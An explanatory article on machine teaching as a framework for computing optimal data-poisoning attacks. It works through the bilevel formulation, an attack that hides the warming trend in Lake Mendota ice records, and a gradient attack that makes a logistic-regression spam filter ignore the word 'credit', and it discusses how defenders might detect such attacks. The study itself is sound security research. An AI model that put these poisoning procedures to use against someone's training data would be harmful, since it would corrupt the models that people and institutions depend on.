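# Machine teaching as a framework for optimal training-set attacks

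## The attacker as a teacher: definitions and the general problem

Machine teaching is the problem of finding the best training data for making a learning algorithm produce a model chosen in advance. Zhu (2015), in *Machine Teaching*, presented it as the inverse of machine learning, because the teacher works back from a model to data. The obvious use is education, but the mathematics also applies when the teacher intends harm. An attacker who can tamper with a spam filter's training data and wants to produce a particular bad filter faces the same problem. In 2015 Shike Mei and Xiaojin Zhu, computer scientists at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, used this observation to compute optimal training-set attacks, also called data poisoning.

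### What a learner does

A training set is a collection of examples. Each example usually pairs features x, which are numbers describing a thing, with a response or label y, which is the answer for that thing. For an email, the features might be word frequencies and the label "spam" or "not spam". A model is a rule for predicting y from x, and its parameters θ are the numbers that specify the rule. Because θ fully determines the model, the literature uses θ for both.

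To choose among models, a learning algorithm needs a measure of error. The loss ℓ(x, y, θ) is a number that grows as the model's prediction for x departs from y. An algorithm could simply pick the model with the smallest total loss, but on a small training set that model may owe its parameters to accidents in the data. Most algorithms therefore add a regulariser, a penalty on large parameters, with a weight λ called the regularisation strength. The learned model is the one that makes the sum of the two smallest:

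θ̂(D) = the θ that minimises Σ ℓ(x, y, θ) + λ‖θ‖², summing over all examples (x, y) in the training set D.

*An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) uses this as its standard learner. Depending on ℓ, the learner is linear regression, logistic regression or a support vector machine.

In a made-up example, a courier firm predicts delivery time y, in minutes, from distance x, in kilometres, with the model y = θx. Its loss is the squared error (θx − y)², and λ is 1. The firm has logged two trips: 1 km in 2 minutes and 2 km in 5 minutes. The minimum is at θ̂(D) = Σxy / (Σx² + λ), which gives (2 + 10) / (1 + 4 + 1) = 2 minutes per kilometre. Without the regulariser, which pulls the slope towards zero, the answer would be 12/5, or 2.4.

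### Teaching as the inverse of learning

A learner in this sense is a fixed function that takes a training set D and returns a model θ̂(D). Many training sets lead to the same model. The courier firm would also have learned 2 minutes per kilometre from a log holding only its second trip, since 10 / (4 + 1) = 2, or from a single trip of 1 km in 4 minutes. Infinitely many other logs would give the same result.

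Teaching inverts the learner's function from training sets to models. The teacher starts from a target model θ* and considers all the training sets that would lead the learner to θ*, which are called teaching sets. It then chooses the one that takes the least effort. If effort is measured by the number of examples, this is the smallest teaching set, and its size is the teaching dimension. Zhu and colleagues compare the process to sending a coded message, in which the teacher encodes θ* as data and the learning algorithm is a decoder that the teacher cannot change.

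The courier example shows how much depends on the decoder. Suppose a teacher wants the firm to learn 2 minutes per kilometre and supplies one example that fits this exactly, 1 km in 2 minutes. A learner with no regulariser would return 2, but the firm's learner returns 2 / (1 + 1) = 1. To make it return 2, the teacher has to overstate the time as 4 minutes. Zhu and colleagues give the general rule that a single example with feature x must have the response θ*x + λθ*/x, where the second term exactly cancels the shrinkage.

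Knowing the target can greatly reduce the number of examples needed. Zhu and colleagues consider a learner that must find the threshold between 0 and 1 where the correct label switches from negative to positive. To get within 0.001 of the threshold from random examples, the learner needs on the order of 1,000. A learner that can choose which points to have labeled needs about 10, because it can halve the remaining interval each time. A teacher needs only two at any level of precision, one just below the threshold and one just above. An attacker gets only part of this advantage, because the training set usually already contains clean data, which draws the learner away from the attacker's target.

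### The general problem

A teacher who already has a model often cannot install it directly in the student, and so has to teach it through examples. A geologist knows how to tell igneous from sedimentary rock but can only pass this on by showing students samples. Similarly, an attacker may be unable to edit a spam filter but can influence it through the incoming mail on which it keeps retraining. Mei and Zhu (2015), in *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*, expected the problem to grow as more devices learn from their surroundings, since an attacker who cannot reach the code inside such a system may easily reach its data. In their framework, the attacker is the teacher, the victim's learning algorithm is the student, and θ* is the model the attacker wants the victim to have.

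A training-set attack changes the model through its training data, so the attacker has to work out how changes to the data will affect the model that the learning algorithm produces. In the better-known kind of attack, the model is already trained and stays fixed, and the attacker alters an input, such as a few pixels in a picture of a stop sign, so that the model misclassifies it.

There is also a difference from ordinary teaching. A teacher usually begins with nothing, while an attacker usually begins with a clean training set D₀ and runs a greater risk of detection the further the data moves from it. The attacker's problem is then

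minimise R(θ̂(D)) + η·E(D, D₀) over all allowed training sets D,

subject to θ̂(D) being the model that the learner returns from D.

R is the attacker risk, which measures how far the learned model is from what the attacker wants. E is the attacker effort, which measures how much the attacker altered the data, and η sets the weight of effort relative to risk. (Mei and Zhu include this weight in the effort itself, while Zhu and colleagues write it separately.) Because the learner's training is an optimisation, the problem is bilevel, meaning that one optimisation appears in the constraint of another. The attacker solves the outer problem by choosing the data, and the learner solves the inner one by choosing a model, training as usual without accounting for the attack.

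Suppose a rival wants the courier firm to promise deliveries it cannot make. The rival wants the learned slope to be 1 minute per kilometre, so θ* = 1. The rival's options depend on their access to the log, which the formula expresses as the set of allowed D.

| What the rival may do | Poisoned log (km, minutes) | Learned slope |
|---|---|---|
| Change the responses | (1, 0.8), (2, 2.6) | 6/6 = 1 |
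| Change the features | (1, 2), (0, 5) | 2/2 = 1 |
| Remove an item | (1, 2) | 2/2 = 1 |
| Add an item | (1, 2), (2, 5), (3, 1) | 15/15 = 1 |

In classification, changing a response means flipping a label, such as from "spam" to "not spam". The allowed set can also limit how many items the attacker adds, changes or removes, or require additions to come from a pool of normal-looking documents. It can also exclude implausible data. A 1 km trip added by the rival would have to take minus 5 minutes to bring the slope down to 1, so the added trip in the table is longer.

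The attack in the row on features can be found geometrically. With the two times fixed at 2 and 5 minutes, the pairs of distances that produce a slope of 1 form a circle centred on (1, 2.5) with radius 2.5. The true distances, (1, 2), lie inside it. The nearest point on the circle is (1, 0), a change of 2 km, while the point directly opposite, (1, 5), is a change of 3 km. So the best feature attack records the second trip as having covered no distance. An example with x = 0 carries no information about the slope, so the fitted slope is the same as if the trip were missing from the log.

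For the responses, let the risk be the squared distance (θ̂(D) − 1)² and the effort the sum of the squared changes in minutes. Reaching a slope of exactly 1 takes an effort of at least 7.2, and the first row of the table shows the log that achieves this. How far the rival should go depends on η. At η = 0.01, effort carries little weight, and the best attack lowers the slope to about 1.07. At η = 0.14, it stops halfway, at 1.5. At η = 1, it lowers the slope only to 1.88.

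An attacker who finds η hard to set can instead minimise the effort while keeping the risk below some level, or minimise the risk within a limit on effort. Zhu and colleagues give both versions. The first is the natural one for finding the least effort an attack needs.

### A chosen model, or merely a wrong one

The rival above wants the learner to arrive at a particular slope. Mei and Zhu (2015), in *Some Submodular Data-Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learners*, call attacks with a specific target "attractive" because they draw the learner towards it. Their example is a medical data set in which one feature records whether a patient had a vaccine. The attacker wants to flip the sign of that feature's weight and leave all the other weights unchanged, so that an expert who reads the model concludes the opposite of what the clean data supported. A target that alters only one part of the clean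 model also suits an attacker who wants to avoid detection.

Other attackers have no target model and just want the learned model to be bad. In these "repulsive" attacks, the risk is minus the distance between the poisoned model and the clean one, so the attacker gains by moving the model away from the clean one in any direction. The risk can instead be how often the two models agree on future cases. This reflects actual damage more closely, but the attacker must know roughly what those cases will look like.

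Repulsive attacks tend to be harder to compute because the risk is not convex, so there can be separate good answers with worse ones in between. In the courier log, for example, a rival who has an effort budget of 7.2 and only wants the slope to be wrong can push it from 2 down to 1 or up to 3. Both are equally good for the rival, and a search that starts in one direction will not find the other answer.

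Many attacks fall between these two. A spammer may not care about most of the filter's weights as long as one kind of message gets through. Zhu and colleagues handle such cases by setting a condition that the learned model must satisfy. The attacker then looks for the smallest change to the data that makes the model satisfy it.

### What "optimal" means

An attack is optimal only relative to the chosen risk, effort, learner and set of allowed changes. The framework doesn't specify any of these, and Mei and Zhu say that researchers have to define the risk and effort carefully for each problem. Effort is a stand-in for the chance of detection. Measuring it as a sum of squared changes penalizes one large change more than many small ones of the same total size. This is sensible if the victim looks for outliers, but less so if the victim checks a random sample of records against their source.

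The best lesson can depend on how effort is defined. *Machine Teaching for Bayesian Learners in the Exponential Family* (Zhu, 2013) uses the threshold learner again, but now the learner has trouble telling close examples apart. If effort depends only on the number of examples, the best lesson is two examples as close together as possible on either side of the threshold. If effort also increases as the examples get closer, by c divided by the gap between them, the best gap is exactly c.

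Changing the learner matters just as much. Removing the second courier trip leaves a log with a single trip of 1 km in 2 minutes, which gives a slope of 1 when λ = 1. Zhu and colleagues use the same example to show the effect of a teacher assuming the wrong learner. If the teacher assumes λ = 1 but λ is really 2, the slope is 2/3 instead of 1.

Doing nothing can also be optimal. If every available change increases effort by more than it reduces risk, the attacker's best training set is D₀.

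### What the attacker knows

All of this assumes that the attacker knows the clean data and the full learning algorithm, including the value of λ. Mei and Zhu call full knowledge of the algorithm a strong assumption and defend it only as a starting point for understanding optimal attacks. The argument that it describes a worst case comes from earlier work on poisoning. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) assumed that the attacker knows the learner's training data. They conceded that this is generally unrealistic but kept the assumption because it allows a worst-case analysis. They noted that a real attacker could use a substitute data set drawn from the same source.

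The worst-case argument is sound because an attacker who knows less must still choose from the same allowed training sets, and so cannot do the same damage with less than the minimum effort. If a defender can show that some amount of damage takes at least a certain effort, that bound applies to every less informed attacker with the same access. But this requires the true minimum or a proven lower bound on it. A computer search that stops at a good attack shows only that the damage takes no more effort than that attack, and a better attack might take less.

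Real attackers could also be much weaker than the worst case. Zhu and colleagues note that a teacher who is unsure of λ cannot teach a ridge regression learner (the courier firm's kind) an exact target with any finite training set. Such a teacher might still make progress by asking the learner for predictions and working out λ from the answers. *Teaching a black-box learner* (Dasgupta, Hsu and colleagues, 2019) considers a teacher who does not even know which class of models the learner chooses from. Without feedback, this teacher may have to label everything, and probing the learner helps. Being able to query the victim's model may therefore help an attacker considerably.

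The attacker's computation can be hard even with full knowledge. Bilevel problems are NP-hard in general, so no known method solves all of them in time that grows only polynomially with their size. Some cases are manageable, and Mei and Zhu handle several of them by replacing the learner's training problem with its KKT conditions, the equations and inequalities that hold at the optimum.

### Where the idea came from

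Early theories of teaching did not assume that the teacher knew which algorithm the learner used. In *Teachability in Computational Learning*, Shinohara and Miyano (1990) asked when a small number of examples can lead every consistent learner, meaning one whose answer fits all the examples, to the same concept. They proved that finding the smallest such set is NP-complete. In *On the Complexity of Teaching*, Goldman and Kearns (1992) independently developed the same framework and introduced the teaching dimension. They required success with any consistent learner partly to rule out collusion, since a teacher and learner who had agreed on a code beforehand could communicate the answer through the choice of examples, which would make the problem trivial.

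In Zhu's 2013 paper, the teacher is "almost omnipotent". It knows the target and exactly how the learner will respond to any data, but it can act only by supplying examples. The learners are Bayesian, so they start from a prior, a probability distribution over possible models, and update it as data comes in. Zhu wrote the teacher's aim as minimizing loss plus effort, the form that the attack problem later took, and showed that the classical teaching dimension is a special case. He also named poisoning attacks as one application, where the theory would measure an adversary's power and limits.

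One of his examples already has the main features of an attack on a learner that starts with a prior. The learner is estimating the mean of a bell curve whose variance is 1. Its prior is centred on 0, also with variance 1, the target is 1, and each example adds a penalty of 0.1. The best lesson has four examples that average 1.25, because the teacher has to overshoot the target to make up for the prior. The courier firm's teacher had to make the same correction for the regulariser. If the learner's prior variance is below 0.2, the prior is so strong that the teacher does best to give no examples.

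Zhu's method for computing lessons covered only a narrow family of Bayesian models. Attack research dealt with widely used learners but relied mostly on heuristics. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov's attack on support vector machines, for instance, greedily altered one point at a time. Mei and Zhu's bilevel formulation combined the two approaches, and they worked it out for linear regression, logistic regression and support vector machines. *The Security of Latent Dirichlet Allocation* (Mei and Zhu, 2015), a second paper from the same year, applied it to a model that sorts the words of a document collection into topics and has no labels to corrupt.

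## Hiding a warming trend: changing the responses in a linear regression

Linear regression is the only learner for which Mei and Zhu give the best attack as a formula. Their data are the number of days that Lake Mendota in Madison, Wisconsin, was frozen each year from 1900 to 2000. The learner fits a straight line to the 101 points by ordinary least squares, with no regulariser. On the clean data, the line falls by about 0.1 days a year, or ten days over the century, a sign of warming winters. A fictitious attacker wants to hide this trend by making the slope zero or higher. The attacker may change the responses (the day counts) but not the years.

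The sign of a slope is a natural target because people read it as a finding. *Optimal Feature Manipulation Attacks Against Linear Regression* (2020) points out that reversing the sign leads people to misjudge how one quantity changes with another. In this case the trend is real. According to the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), the average duration of ice cover on Madison's lakes has shortened by a month or more since records began in the nineteenth century.

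### How each year pulls on the slope

Write t for the year and y for its count of ice days. The average year is 1950, and the least-squares slope is

slope = Σ (t − 1950)·y / Σ (t − 1950)².

The squared deviations in the denominator sum to 85,850. The slope is a weighted sum of the day counts, where each weight is the year minus 1950, divided by 85,850. An extra ice day in 2000 raises the slope by 50/85,850, or about 0.0006. An extra day in 1900 lowers it by the same amount, and an extra day in 1950 doesn't change it.

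This formula removes the inner half of the bilevel problem, since the attacker can read off the learner's answer for any set of responses. If δ is the change to a year's count, the slope reaches zero or more when

Σ (t − 1950)·δ ≥ 0.1 × 85,850 = 8,585.

Mei and Zhu set the attacker's risk to zero if the slope has the desired sign and to infinity otherwise. This removes the trade-off between risk and effort, so the attacker looks for the smallest changes that give the slope that sign.

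The paper's derivation assumes that the clean slope is positive and that the attacker wants it at or below zero. In the lake experiment, the clean slope is negative and the attacker wants it at or above zero, but the paper keeps the condition "at or below zero". The clean data already meet that condition, so the best attack would be to change nothing. Zhu's (2018) slides, *Machine Teaching and its Applications*, give the correct condition, a slope of at least zero.

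Mei and Zhu also give the slope only as −0.1. The day counts below are calculated from that rounded value and do not appear in the paper. If the true slope were −0.12, every change would be a fifth larger.

### Two ways to measure the effort

Suppose first that effort is the sum of the squared changes. The 101 day counts can be treated as the coordinates of a point in 101-dimensional space. The data sets with a slope of exactly zero form a flat boundary in that space, and the clean data lie on the wrong side of it. The sum of squared changes is the squared distance the point moves, so the best attack projects the clean data onto the boundary along the shortest path, which meets the boundary at a right angle.

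The direction at right angles to the boundary is the list of weights. If a is that list and β̂ is the clean slope, Mei and Zhu's solution is δ = −β̂·a / (aᵀa), where aᵀa is the sum of the squared weights. For the lake, that sum is 1/85,850, and the solution becomes

δ = 0.1 × (t − 1950).

The attack subtracts five ice days from 1900, adds five to 2000, and changes the counts for the years between in proportion to their distance from 1950. The gains and losses total 255 days but cancel out, so the average count stays the same and the line pivots about its midpoint until it is flat. The rival who falsified the courier firm's times did the same thing on a smaller scale, changing the time of the 2 km trip by twice as much as the time of the 1 km trip.

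If effort is instead the sum of the absolute changes, every altered day adds the same amount of effort, however many days the attacker has already altered in that year. An altered day also changes the slope in proportion to the year's distance from 1950. The attacker therefore has no reason to change any year except those farthest from 1950. Changing one end year by 8,585/50, or about 172 days, flattens the line. Mei and Zhu's attack raises the last year's count. Lowering the 1900 count by 172 days would take the same effort, but the table in Knox (1995), in *History of Madison Lakes Ice Duration*, lists only 107 ice days for the winter of 1900–01, so the count would become negative.

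A single year can do all this because squared error puts no limit on how much one response can influence the fit. For the same reason, one example can teach such a learner any target. Measuring the attacker's effort by the squared size of the changes discourages a large change to a single response.

An attacker might also want to keep the largest single change as small as possible. The best attack then lowers every value before 1950 and raises every value after it by the same amount, about 3.4 days.

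| Effort the attacker minimises | Years altered | Largest change (days) | Total change (days) | Sum of squared changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of squared changes | 100 | 5 | 255 | 859 |
| Sum of absolute changes | 1 | 172 | 172 | 29,481 |
| Largest single change | 100 | 3.4 | 337 | 1,133 |

All three attacks produce a flat line. The single-year attack takes the least effort if effort is measured by the total change in days, but 34 times the minimum if it is measured by the sum of squared changes. A trend twice as steep would double the minimum total change and quadruple the minimum sum of squares.

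### Where a defender should look

Mei and Zhu suggest that a defender use the form of the optimal attack to choose which data human analysts should examine. Against an attacker who minimises the total change, they recommend examining the extreme items. This works very well for the lake, because the altered year ends up about 165 days further above the fitted line than before. In Zhu's plots, the vertical axis stops at 140 days for the squared-effort attack but runs to 300 for the single-year attack.

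The same advice is useless against the squared-effort attack. That attack changes each count by as much as it changes the fitted line in that year, so the gap between the two, called the residual, stays the same. Any test for outliers among the residuals will give the same result as on the clean data.

The altered counts don't look odd by themselves either. In Knox's table, the ice season fell from 120 days in 1964–65 to 65 the following winter, a drop eleven times as large as the biggest change in the attack. The dates also depend partly on judgement. According to the Wisconsin State Climatology Office's *Madison Lake Ice*, observers passed the rules down by oral tradition, and one criterion for Lake Mendota is whether someone could row a boat between Picnic Point and Maple Bluff. A change of a few days would be hard to dispute from the numbers alone.

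Checking records against their original source works much better here. If the attacker rounds the squared-effort changes to whole days, with halves rounded away from zero, the slope still ends up just above zero. Only nine years keep their true counts, so a defender who checks any ten years against the observers' notes will find a false one. Ten random checks would have only about a one-in-ten chance of catching the single-year attack. This assumes that the notes are genuine, because if the attacker is the observer, there is no true record to compare with.

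The attack is optimal only against a learner that fits one straight line, so a defender can also look for the decline by comparing decades. The ice did not decline in a straight line. Knox described conditions as nearly steady from around 1890 until 1979, with a slow decrease afterwards. In the table, the average season was 106.7 days for winters that began in the 1970s and 91.2 for those that began in the 1980s, a drop of 15.5 days. The squared-effort attack raises these averages to about 109.2 and 94.7, which leaves a drop of 14.5 days, so anyone who compared the decades would still see most of the decline.

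### Would anyone believe the altered year?

The single-year attack adds 172 days to one year's ice season. That addition alone exceeds the longest season on record, which the Wisconsin State Climatology Office's *Madison Lakes Ice Summary* (2023) gives as 161 days, in 1880–81. An attacker who wants to avoid detection would not submit such a number, however small the total change. The three measures in the table above are all p-norms, which depend only on the sizes of the changes, not on whether the resulting data are believable.

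Experimental evidence for this objection comes from research on attacks that alter the inputs of trained image classifiers. Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, asked people to increase the distortion in photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat until they just noticed a difference. The analysis used the 42 of 68 participants who passed the attention checks. One comparison distorted 288 red colour values in the cat picture. The median participant noticed the change at a strength of 62 when these values were scattered at random, but at 37 when they were around the cat's eyes. Every p-norm assigns the same size to both distortions at equal strength, so no p-norm can explain the difference.

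Participants in that experiment could see the original picture, which a person inspecting training data usually cannot, and they judged photographs rather than day counts. The result still undermines the common habit of using a p-norm because other papers do, and shows the need to check that it fits the data in question. Of 32 attack papers that Sen and colleagues surveyed, 27 used pixel p-norms, and half of those did so because other papers had.

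Limits on believable values can go into the set of allowed training sets instead of the attacker's effort function. Alfeld, Zhu and Barford (2016) showed how to write such limits as linear inequalities in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Autoregressive Models*. In one example, a hacker uses hijacked computers to inflate the traffic figures a website uses to forecast its visits. The hacker can add only so many false visits a day and cannot remove real ones, so each day's change must lie between zero and a fixed cap. Their attacks alter the inputs to a forecasting model that is already trained, but the same inequalities can restrict changes to training data.

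Such limits can determine whether an attack succeeds. In an experiment with natural gas prices, Alfeld and colleagues gave two attackers the same small budget and let them raise past prices but not lower them. The attacker who wanted two spikes in the forecast came close to the best achievable result, but the one who wanted two dips could not produce the first dip, which an attack outside the limits would have produced.

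The limits can also come from what someone in the attacker's position could plausibly do. *Attacking Data Transforming Learners at Training Time* (Alfeld, Vartanian and colleagues, 2019) describes the seller of a company who wants the buyer's regression to forecast rising profits. The seller can move profit from one quarter to another by rescheduling sales or large purchases, so that each false figure is backed by a real transaction.

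For Lake Mendota, one could require every altered count to stay between 47 and 161 days, the shortest and longest seasons on record by 2000. An attacker working from Knox's counts could then cut the first three winters of the century to 47 days each and take about 15 days off the fourth. The changes would total about 175 days, only slightly more than the 172 needed without the limits. Each count would have a precedent, but three record-low winters in a row would still attract attention.

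A cap on the change to each year prevents this. With a cap of ten days, the attacker who minimises the total change has to alter 19 years, mostly by the full ten days. This makes the attack much harder to see and raises the total by about 9%, to 187 days. Further limits could tie each count to that of neighbouring Lake Monona, but they would have to be loose, since Knox's table has 96 days for Mendota and 127 for Monona in 1940–41. The framework can accommodate any of these limits, but somebody who knows what a false ice record would look like has to supply them.

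A tight enough cap makes the attack impossible. If no count can move by more than three days, an attacker can add at most 3 × 2,550/85,850, or about 0.089, to the slope, where 2,550 is the sum of all the years' distances from 1950. The slope would then be about −0.01, which is still negative. A defender who could guarantee that every count was within three days of its true value would therefore know that no change to the responses had turned a decline of 0.1 days a year into a flat line.

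## Making a spam filter ignore a word: logistic regression

The attacker who flattened the lake's trend could work backwards from a formula for the learner's answer. Most learners have no such formula. Computing the best training set for them is especially hard, according to Gambella, Ghaddar and Naoum-Sawaya (2019) in *Optimization Problems for Machine Learning*, who call the general problem open. Mei and Zhu's method needs only an equation that the learned model satisfies. In one demonstration, they attack a spam filter that uses logistic regression. The attacker wants the filter to ignore the word "credit", which helps it recognise spam, and to treat everything else much as before.

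### The filter and the attacker's goal

Logistic regression turns an email's features into a probability that the email is spam. It multiplies each feature x_j by a weight w_j, adds up the products and a constant b, called the bias, and applies the logistic function σ(a) = 1/(1 + e^(−a)), which rises from 0 to 1, to the total. The word "credit" raises the probability of spam if its weight is positive and has no effect if its weight is zero.

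Let the label y be +1 for spam and −1 for other mail, and let p_i be the probability that the model gives to the wrong label for email i:

p_i = 1 − σ(y_i(w·x_i + b)).

The loss on that email is −log(1 − p_i), which is close to zero when the model is nearly certain of the right label. The learner chooses the w and b that minimise

Σ −log(1 − p_i) + (λ/2)‖w‖².

The factor of a half simplifies the derivatives. It also means that λ = 1 is half as strong a penalty here as it was for the courier firm.

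The attacker may change any feature of any email but no labels. If X is the table of all the features and X₀ is the clean version, the attacker minimises

½‖w − w*‖² + (η/2)‖X − X₀‖²,

where w is the set of weights that the filter learns from X and w* is the target. The effort is half the sum of the squared changes, weighted by η.

### Replacing the training with an equation

A function is convex if a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. A smooth convex function is at its lowest value wherever its slope is zero. If the learner's objective is such a function, the attacker can replace "w is the result of training on X" with "the slope of the learner's objective at w is zero". This turns the bilevel problem into an ordinary optimisation problem with equations as constraints.

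Some learners also have to obey constraints, such as gᵢ(θ) ≤ 0 or hᵢ(θ) = 0, and their best model may lie at the edge of what the constraints allow, where the slope is not zero. The KKT conditions cover this case. They attach a number, called a multiplier, to each constraint, uᵢ for the inequalities and vᵢ for the equalities, and require four things:

- The slope of the objective, plus the slopes of the constraints weighted by their multipliers, is zero (stationarity).
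- The model satisfies all the constraints.
- No uᵢ is negative.
- Each product uᵢgᵢ(θ) is zero, so an inequality affects the solution only when the model is at its limit.

The replacement needs a convex learner, a finding that Dempe (2023) credits to the economist James Mirrlees. Without convexity, the slope can also be zero at a peak or in a shallow dip, so the attacker's calculation could settle on a model that satisfies the equation but that training would never produce. Mei and Zhu also require the learner's problem to be regular, meaning its constraints are well behaved enough for the KKT conditions to hold at the optimum.

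Logistic regression has no constraints, so only stationarity remains. For every feature j, the learned weights satisfy

λw_j = Σ p_i y_i x_ij.

Each email pulls the weight on "credit" up if it is spam and down if it is not. The strength of the pull is the email's frequency of "credit" multiplied by p_i, so an email that the filter already classifies correctly with confidence pulls very little. The weight settles where the emails' total pull equals the regulariser's pull towards zero. The learner does not penalise the bias, so the bias must satisfy Σ p_i y_i = 0.

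Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt (2026) prove in *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* that these equations have only one solution when the learner penalises the bias along with the weights. The loss never curves downwards, and the penalty adds a fixed amount of upward curvature in every direction, so the objective has exactly one lowest point. The solution is also unique with an unpenalised bias, as long as the training set contains both labels.

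### How the weights respond to the data

The attacker still needs to know how the learned weights would change if one number in one email changed. Write the stationarity equation as f_j = λw_j − Σ p_i y_i x_ij = 0. After a small change to the data, retraining must bring every f_j back to zero. Let A be the matrix of derivatives of f with respect to the weights, and B the matrix of its derivatives with respect to the data. Then A × (change in w) + B × (change in X) = 0, and so

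∂w/∂X = −A⁻¹B.

The implicit function theorem guarantees this result if f is continuously differentiable and A is invertible. It gives the derivative of the learned weights without requiring a formula for the weights. For a learner with constraints, the multipliers are also unknowns, so A has extra columns for them.

For logistic regression, the entries of the two matrices are

A: ∂f_j/∂w_k = Σ p_i(1 − p_i) x_ij x_ik + λ·[j = k]

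B: ∂f_j/∂x_ik = p_i(1 − p_i) w_k x_ij − p_i y_i·[j = k]

where [j = k] is 1 if j and k are the same feature and 0 otherwise. Since λ is positive, A is always invertible.

The published version of A has a misprint, with the weight on the attacker's effort where the regularisation strength λ should be. In the spam experiment, Mei and Zhu set the effort weight to 0.01. They also set the parameter C to 0.01 in LIBLINEAR, the software that trains the filter, but C multiplies the loss instead of the penalty, so it corresponds to λ = 100. Anyone who programmed the printed formula could badly overestimate how much the weights respond.

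Both matrices also leave out the bias, treating it as fixed while the data changes. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer* (2018) gives a derivative for logistic regression that includes the extra row and column needed for the bias. Omitting them makes the direction of each step less accurate, but it does not make a failed attack look successful, because the attacker retrains the filter after every step and measures the risk on the retrained weights.

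### One example, worked by hand

For a learner with one feature, no bias and λ = 1, trained on a single example at x = 2 labelled +1, the stationarity equation is w = 2p, where p = 1/(1 + e^(2w)). The solution is w ≈ 0.521, with p ≈ 0.261.

Both matrices are now single numbers. A is 0.193 × 4 + 1 = 1.771, where 0.193 is p(1 − p). B is 0.193 × 0.521 × 2 − 0.261, or about −0.060. The derivative of the learned weight with respect to x is therefore 0.060/1.771, or about 0.034. Moving the example from 2 to 2.1 would raise the weight by only about 0.003.

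The response is so small because the two parts of B largely offset each other. A larger x gives the example more leverage over the weight, which adds 0.261. It also makes the example easier to classify, which lowers p and weakens the pull, and this subtracts 0.201. At larger values of x, the loss of pull outweighs the gain in leverage.

| Position of the example, x | Probability of the wrong label, p | Learned weight, w | Derivative of w with respect to x |
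|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.401 | 0.401 | 0.246 |
| 2 | 0.261 | 0.521 | 0.034 |
| 3 | 0.173 | 0.520 | −0.022 |
| 10 | 0.034 | 0.336 | −0.018 |

The weight peaks at about 0.528, near x = 2.4, so one example can have only a limited effect on this learner. In the lake data, by contrast, an attacker could move the slope as far as they liked with a false day count.

### Searching for the attack

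With the derivative in hand, the attacker can improve the training set step by step:

1. Train the learner on the current data.
2. Use −A⁻¹B to work out how the risk changes with each feature of each email, and add the derivative of the effort, η(X − X₀). The result is the gradient, the direction in which the attacker's objective rises fastest.
3. Move the data a short distance in the opposite direction.
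4. If the new data fall outside the allowed set, replace them with the nearest allowed data.
5. Retrain and repeat.

This is projected gradient descent, and the replacement in step 4 is the projection. The update rule printed in Mei and Zhu's paper adds the gradient to the data, but descent has to subtract it, because adding it would make the attacker's objective worse at every step.

The full matrix ∂w/∂X is large. The spam data have 4,601 emails with 57 features each, so it has about 15 million entries. The attacker doesn't have to compute them all. It is enough to find q = A⁻¹(w − w*), which means solving 57 equations once per round. The derivative of the risk with respect to the features of email i is then

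p_i y_i q − p_i(1 − p_i)(q·x_i) w.

Suppose the current weights differ from the target mainly in giving too much weight to "credit", so that q is large and positive for that word and small elsewhere. A step against the first term lowers the "credit" feature in spam and raises it in legitimate mail, most of all in emails the filter misclassifies. A step against the second term makes emails that already contain the word look more like spam on every feature. Spam that contains "credit" then becomes easier to classify and raises the word's weight less during training, while legitimate mail that contains it becomes harder to classify and lowers the weight more.

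### Why a convex learner does not make the attack convex

The learner's problem is convex in w when the data are fixed. The attacker varies both the data and the weights, and the stationarity equation contains their product because p_i depends on w·x_i. The pairs of data and weights that satisfy the equation therefore form a curved set. In the one-example case, x = 0 goes with a weight of 0 and x = 2 with a weight of 0.521. Halfway between them is x = 1 with a weight of 0.261, but the learner returns 0.401 for x = 1. Optimising over such a set is generally not a convex problem, so a downhill search can stop at an attack that is not the best.

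This happens even with a single example. Suppose the clean example is at x = 3, where the learned weight is 0.520, and the target weight is 0, with η = 0.01. In the table, the weight falls as x increases from 3, so gradient descent increases x. It stops near x = 4.6, where the weight is still 0.47 and the attacker's objective is 0.124. Moving the example to x = 0.12 would be a far better attack, with a weight of 0.06 and an objective of 0.043, but the search would first have to cross the peak at x = 2.4.

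### Removing "credit" from a filter

Mei and Zhu tested the method on Spambase, a public collection of 4,601 emails described in *SPAM E-mail Database* (Hopkins, Reeber and colleagues, 1999). The 1,813 spam messages came from a postmaster and from people who had filed spam, and the other 2,788 emails came from filed work and personal mail. Of the 57 features, 48 give the percentage of an email's words that are a particular word, six do the same for characters, and three measure runs of capital letters. On average, "credit" makes up 0.086% of an email's words, or about one in 1,170.

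To create a target filter, Mei and Zhu set the frequency of "credit" to zero in every email and trained on the result. The target has no weight on "credit" and similar weights to the original filter on the other features. The edited emails are a teaching set for the target, so training can reach it. They are also a baseline attack, since an attacker could submit them as they are.

Deleting the word "credit" everywhere took an effort of 390. The optimised attack reduced the risk to about zero with an effort of 232, 41% less. It lowered the word's frequency in spam and raised it in other mail.

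The stationarity equation explains the saving. For the weight on "credit" to be zero, the upward pull from spam has to equal the downward pull from other mail:

Σ over spam of p_i × (frequency of "credit") = Σ over other mail of p_i × (frequency of "credit").

Deleting the word makes both sides zero, but the attacker only needs them to be equal. The optimised attack lowers the left side and raises the right until they are equal, and the word can remain in the data. The attack can also focus on the emails with the largest p_i, where changing the word's frequency by a given amount has the most effect.

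It is unclear what the two effort figures measure. The mean and standard deviation that Hopkins and colleagues list for "credit" suggest that deleting the word should take an effort of about 6 under the paper's formula, with a weight of 0.01. The absolute changes would add up to about 394 percentage points, close to the reported 390. If the figures are such sums, the attack altered the average email by about 0.05 percentage points, or one word in 2,000. But the search minimised squared changes, and the saving on that measure could be larger or smaller than 41%.

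The changes may have been easy to see, because Mei and Zhu say that the attack "drastically increases" the count of "credit" in legitimate emails.

### How realistic is the attack?

This attacker has far more access than a spammer would. A spammer can send new messages but cannot edit the work and personal mail that a company has already filed, and the optimised attack relies on such edits. Where the gradient is zero, the change to each email equals the negative derivative of the risk for that email, divided by η. Since p_i is never exactly zero, the best attack alters practically every email in the collection, if only slightly.

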